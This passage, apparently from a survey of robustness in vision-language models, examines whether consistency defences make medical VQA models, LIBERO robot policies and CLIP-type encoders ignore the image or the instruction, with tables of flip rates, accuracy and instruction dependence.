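Yes/no questions make this kind of failure easy to miss because a guess is often right. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, removed the images from a set of more varied visual questions. Six open models answered 40% to 69% of the original questions correctly with the images, but only 5% to 9% without them. On questions like these, a model that stopped using the image would lose most of its accuracy, so the failure would be noticeable without a separate test.

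### Full LoRA and Targeted LoRA

Targeted LoRA is Sadanandan and Behzadan's consistency training applied to layers 15 to 19 of MedGemma-4B. Full LoRA applies the same training to all 34 layers. The table gives pair-level flip rates and accuracy from PSF-Med.

| Model | Boston: flips | Boston: accuracy | Spain: flips | Spain: accuracy | Vietnam: flips | Vietnam: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
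| MedGemma-4B | 6.7% | 88.3% | 13.1% | 59.0% | 12.7% | 57.2% |
| Targeted LoRA | 4.2% | 89.9% | 7.5% | 82.1% | 8.5% | 74.7% |
| Full LoRA | 3.3% | 84.3% | 10.3% | 40.0% | 5.8% | 53.5% |

Full LoRA has a lower flip rate than Targeted LoRA on the Boston images, but on the Spanish images its accuracy is less than half that of Targeted LoRA and well below that of the untrained model. On the Vietnamese images it has the lowest flip rate and the lowest accuracy of the three. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that Full LoRA memorised patterns in the text.

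The table in which Targeted LoRA looks like a clear success includes no test of grounding. *Consistent but Dangerous* adds one by removing the image from the input. It calls an answer "dangerous" if it stays the same under every paraphrase and without the image. On 98 Boston questions, half of them with the answer "yes", the share of dangerous answers was 25.5% for the untrained model, 58.2% for Targeted LoRA and 78.6% for Full LoRA.

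Part of that rise follows from the definition of a dangerous answer. Only consistent answers can count as dangerous, so any defence that reduces flips increases the number of answers that can. The same problem affects the paper's headline correlation of −0.89 between flip rate and dangerous share. A fairer measure is the share of all answers, consistent or not, that change when the image is removed. The paper's counts give the following figures, with question-level flip rates.

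| Model | Boston: flips | Boston: changed without image | Spain: flips | Spain: changed without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 42.9% | 44.9% | 81.7% | 57.1% |
| Targeted LoRA | 20.4% | 34.7% | 43.6% | 28.2% |
| Full LoRA | 4.1% | 19.4% | 23.8% | 21.5% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 30.8% | 20.5% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| LLaVA-Rad with LoRA | 21.8% | 32.1% | 25.4% | 35.1% |

The concern remains after this correction. Full LoRA more than halved the share of Boston answers that depended on the image. Targeted LoRA reduced the number of such answers from 44 to 34, which could be partly due to chance. In contrast, the same kind of training reduced LLaVA-Rad's flips on the Boston questions and made more of its answers depend on the image.

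The Spanish results need more caution than the paper gives them. With the X-ray, the untrained MedGemma-4B answered 42.3% of the 861 questions correctly. Removing the X-ray changed 492 answers, and the published accuracies imply that only about six of those had been right. The questions are yes/no, so the other 486 or so went from wrong to right, and the model would have scored about 98% without any X-ray. Answering "yes" every time would score 81%, so the wording of the questions must reveal many of the remaining answers. A model gains accuracy on this set by ignoring the image, so the rise from 42.3% to 71.7% with Targeted LoRA is not evidence that the model reads X-rays better. Some of the method's gain on PSF-Med's Spanish questions may have the same source.

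A question without its image is also an unusual input, which could disturb a model for reasons unrelated to evidence. As a check, Sadanandan and Behzadan gave the models a black image, and 97% to 100% of the "dangerous" answers stayed the same. With other patients' X-rays, 78% to 97% did. The image may still have affected the models when their answers didn't change, since removing it noticeably shifted LLaVA-Rad's probabilities on the Spanish questions, though rarely by enough to change "yes" to "no".

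*Consistent but Dangerous* proposes a training loss that would reward consistency only when the model's answer differs from the one it gives without the image. But on balanced questions, the answer it gives without the image is correct about half the time, so the loss would fail to reward many correct answers. Training on pairs of X-rays with opposite answers to the same question would avoid this.

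### Giving a robot the wrong instruction

For robots, Li and colleagues put a model in the scene for one LIBERO task and gave it the training instruction for another task in the same suite. They then counted how often it completed the scene's original task anyway. From this they computed the language share:

language share = (success with right instruction − success with wrong instruction) / success with right instruction

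OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 96.8% of LIBERO-Spatial trials with the right instruction and 74.4% with the wrong one. Its language share, the fraction of its success lost when the instruction is wrong, was therefore 23%. This is an upper limit on how much the robot needs the instruction, because a wrong instruction can make it fail at tasks it would have completed with no instruction.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, left the instruction blank instead, as part of a study of five VLAs. The table combines the two sets of results. The blank-instruction figures come from separate runs, in which success with the right instruction was 91% to 100%. The last column gives the change in success, in percentage points, when Li and colleagues used one paraphrase per episode.

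| Model | Suite | Right instruction | Wrong instruction | Blank instruction | Change under paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 85.6% | 2.4% | – | −38.0 |
| OpenVLA | Object | 87.6% | 1.2% | – | −15.6 |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 76.0% | 0.0% | – | −36.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Spatial | 96.8% | 74.4% | 58.0% | −1.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 98.0% | 96.4% | 96.0% | −1.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 100.0% | 0.0% | 12.0% | −10.4 |
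| π0.5 | Spatial | 98.8% | 72.4% | 55.0% | −1.2 |
| π0.5 | Object | 98.0% | 32.0% | 31.6% | +1.0 |
| π0.5 | Goal | 97.2% | 0.0% | 5.8% | −7.2 |

Paraphrasing caused a statistically clear drop in the two stronger models' success only on LIBERO-Goal, where all of their success depends on the instruction. This is partly because paraphrasing has less room to lower success on the other suites. If a paraphrase misleads the robot no more than another task's instruction does, it can lower success by at most the difference between the columns for right and wrong instructions. For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Object, that difference is only 1.6 points, so its stability there is not evidence that it understands paraphrases.

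But a robot can depend on its instruction and still be robust to paraphrasing. About two thirds of π0.5's success on LIBERO-Object depends on the instruction, yet paraphrasing caused no measurable drop in success. On LIBERO-Goal, paraphrasing removed 7% of the instruction-dependent success for π0.5 and 10% for OpenVLA-OFT, compared with 48% for the original OpenVLA.

Blank and wrong instructions test slightly different things. On LIBERO-Spatial, OpenVLA-OFT did better with a wrong instruction than with none. Every task in that suite is to put a black bowl on a plate, so a wrong instruction still describes most of the task. A blank instruction is also unlike anything in the model's training, so it may cause failures that have little to do with the missing information.

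The wrong-instruction test records only whether the robot did the original task, so it can't distinguish a robot that obeyed the new instruction from one that became confused. Xie and Alanwar separated the two by counting how often the robot carried out the new instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did so 97% of the time on LIBERO-Goal, which shows that its zero in the table came from following the new instruction, not from confusion. There is no such figure for the original OpenVLA.

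### Why studies disagree about robots and language

Some studies conclude that VLAs ignore language, and others that small changes in wording make them fail. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well on LIBERO-Object when the instructions were blank, and concluded that it behaves more like a model with no language input. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx", and the robot still fetched the salad dressing. By contrast, the heavy losses in LIBERO-Para all come from paraphrased LIBERO-Goal instructions.

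Much of the disagreement disappears once the suites are separated. In LIBERO-Object the arrangement of objects reveals the task, whereas in LIBERO-Goal only the instruction does. Lian and colleagues saw this divide when they trained a model without instructions, and Zhan and colleagues saw it even after applying a method meant to strengthen the influence of language. When Zhan and colleagues replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something", the robot model π0 completed 96.2% of the tasks on LIBERO-Object and 5.4% on LIBERO-Goal. A paraphrase can therefore do little harm in LIBERO-Object but much more in LIBERO-Goal.

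*LIBERO-Plus* reports significant deterioration only on LIBERO-Long, a suite of longer tasks, which conflicts with the 12% success that Grant and colleagues measured for the same model on LIBERO-Goal with blank instructions. The 12% figure is easier to believe, because a robot facing a scene with ten possible tasks and no instruction can only guess.

Whether a model needs the instruction evidently depends on how it was trained as well as on the scene. With blank instructions on LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96.0% of the time, π0.5 succeeded 31.6% of the time, and a smaller model, SmolVLA, never succeeded. SmolVLA also failed all 12 trials in which it received an empty, one-word or irrelevant prompt, although it succeeded in 11 of 12 with the true instruction. But another version of SmolVLA, trained on the MetaWorld benchmark, succeeded on 82% of the easy tasks there with a blank prompt,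 compared with 85% with the right one.

SmolVLA on LIBERO and the original OpenVLA depend almost completely on the instruction. But OpenVLA, at least, relies more on the instruction's wording than its meaning, since it often fails on a paraphrase. A high language share therefore rules out a model that ignores language, but doesn't establish that the robot understands the instruction.

When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials, which is a more direct sign of poor understanding. This is unsurprising because LIBERO contains no prohibitions to learn from, but stability under rewording is plainly wrong here. Information about the prompt does reach the models, since a simple classifier could identify the kind of prompt from their later layers with over 99% accuracy, even where the prompt barely affected behaviour.

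### Changing what a caption means

Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, measured both properties on the same images. Lee tested nine CLIP-type image-text encoders on 40,000 photographs, each with five human captions, and edited the captions in two ways. Some edits preserved a caption's meaning, mostly by adding a phrase such as "a photo of" and sometimes by changing the sentence structure or replacing minor words. Other edits replaced one word to change the object, its colour or the number of objects.

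Let s(I, c) be the model's similarity score for image I and caption c, c′ a paraphrase and c† a caption with a changed meaning. Lee reports three averages:

invariance error = average of |s(I, c) − s(I, c′)|

sensitivity = average of s(I, c) − s(I, c†)

positive rate = share of cases with s(I, c) > s(I, c†)

A good encoder has a low invariance error, a high sensitivity, and a positive rate well above the 50% expected by chance.

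| Encoder | Invariance error | Sensitivity | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 86.6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 90.8% |
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 89.6% |
| SigLIP base, 384 pixels | 0.058 | −0.021 | 46.4% |
| SigLIP large, 384 pixels | 0.013 | 0.002 | 53.8% |
| SigLIP2 base | 0.041 | 0.008 | 64.9% |

An encoder can be stable under paraphrase and still be sensitive to changes in meaning. EVA02-CLIP is the most stable of the encoders compared, and it is also more sensitive than the standard CLIP models. It reacts six times as strongly to a changed meaning as to a paraphrase. The SigLIP models do poorly on both measures.

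Lee attributes SigLIP's weakness to its training loss, which scores each image-caption pair independently, whereas CLIP's ranks the captions in a batch against one another. The failure is so large that a fault in the test set-up is worth ruling out before accepting this explanation. SigLIP is good at classifying photographs, which requires preferring the right object's name to wrong ones, yet in Lee's test the base model preferred the caption with the right object only 47% of the time. The CLIP models already combine the two properties, so the case against a necessary trade-off doesn't depend on SigLIP.

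The test is also lenient for CLIP. With more thorough rewording, EVA02-CLIP's invariance error rose from 0.004 to 0.009, still less than a third of its sensitivity. Changes of number were much harder to detect than changes of object. The best encoder's positive rate was 76% for number and 96% for object. When Lee paraphrased a caption and changed its meaning at the same time, CLIP ViT-B/16's positive rate fell from 86.6% to 74.7%, while EVA02-CLIP's stayed at 90.0%. Tran and Rossetto found that small shifts in score can still reorder search results.

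### What a test of a defence should report

Any test of a defence should pair a change to the input that should not affect the answer with one that should. It should apply both changes to the same questions, before and after the defence, and compare the results with those of a control that had the same amount of training.

For medical yes/no questions, the flip rate should be reported with a second measure based on questions that have a right answer, which a grey image doesn't provide. The best measure would use pairs of X-rays for which the same question has opposite answers, and count a pair as correct only if the model gets both right. A model that ignores the image gives both X-rays the same answer and scores zero, however common the finding is. Where such pairs are unavailable, overall accuracy and a swap test are a reasonable substitute. For robots, success under paraphrase should be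 reported with the rate at which the robot carries out a different, feasible instruction in the same scene. For image-text encoders, Lee's invariance error and positive rate are already suitable to report together.

Training on paraphrases has the best record so far. After Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA on them, its language share on LIBERO-Spatial was still 97%, and its success rate with wrong instructions on LIBERO-Goal was still zero. When they added a consistency loss, that share was 94%, so the loss did not help here either. The robots that Yin and Zhang gave a separate text encoder also still use their instructions, since they were tested on LIBERO-Goal, where a robot that ignored its instruction would fail about nine times in ten.

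Giving a robot another task's instruction is a coarse test, though, because the robot could pass it while overlooking smaller differences. One check used the paraphrases that an author had judged to change the task. On LIBERO-Spatial, these lowered the trained OpenVLA's success by only 1.9 points, compared with 40.2 for the control. Li and colleagues leave open whether the trained model ignores real changes of meaning or the author's labels were too strict.

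Among the medical defences, clamping Feature 3818 passes narrowly. It reduced flips, and the share of answers that changed when the X-ray was swapped for another patient's rose from 30.8% to 32.4%. Canonicalisation left that share about the same, at 30.2%. Full LoRA fails on MedGemma and Targeted LoRA is doubtful, but the LLaVA-Rad result suggests that consistency training doesn't have to cause this failure.

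Voting and abstention can favour answers that ignore the image, although they can't teach a model to ignore it because they don't change the model. Suppose a hospital used MedGemma with Targeted LoRA on the 861 Spanish questions and accepted only answers that were the same under every wording. It would accept 486 answers, of which 95% stayed the same without the X-ray, compared with 72% of all the model's answers. A confidence threshold would not catch the answers that ignore the image either, because *Consistent but Dangerous* found that the models were more confident in these consistent answers than in those that used the image but changed with the wording.
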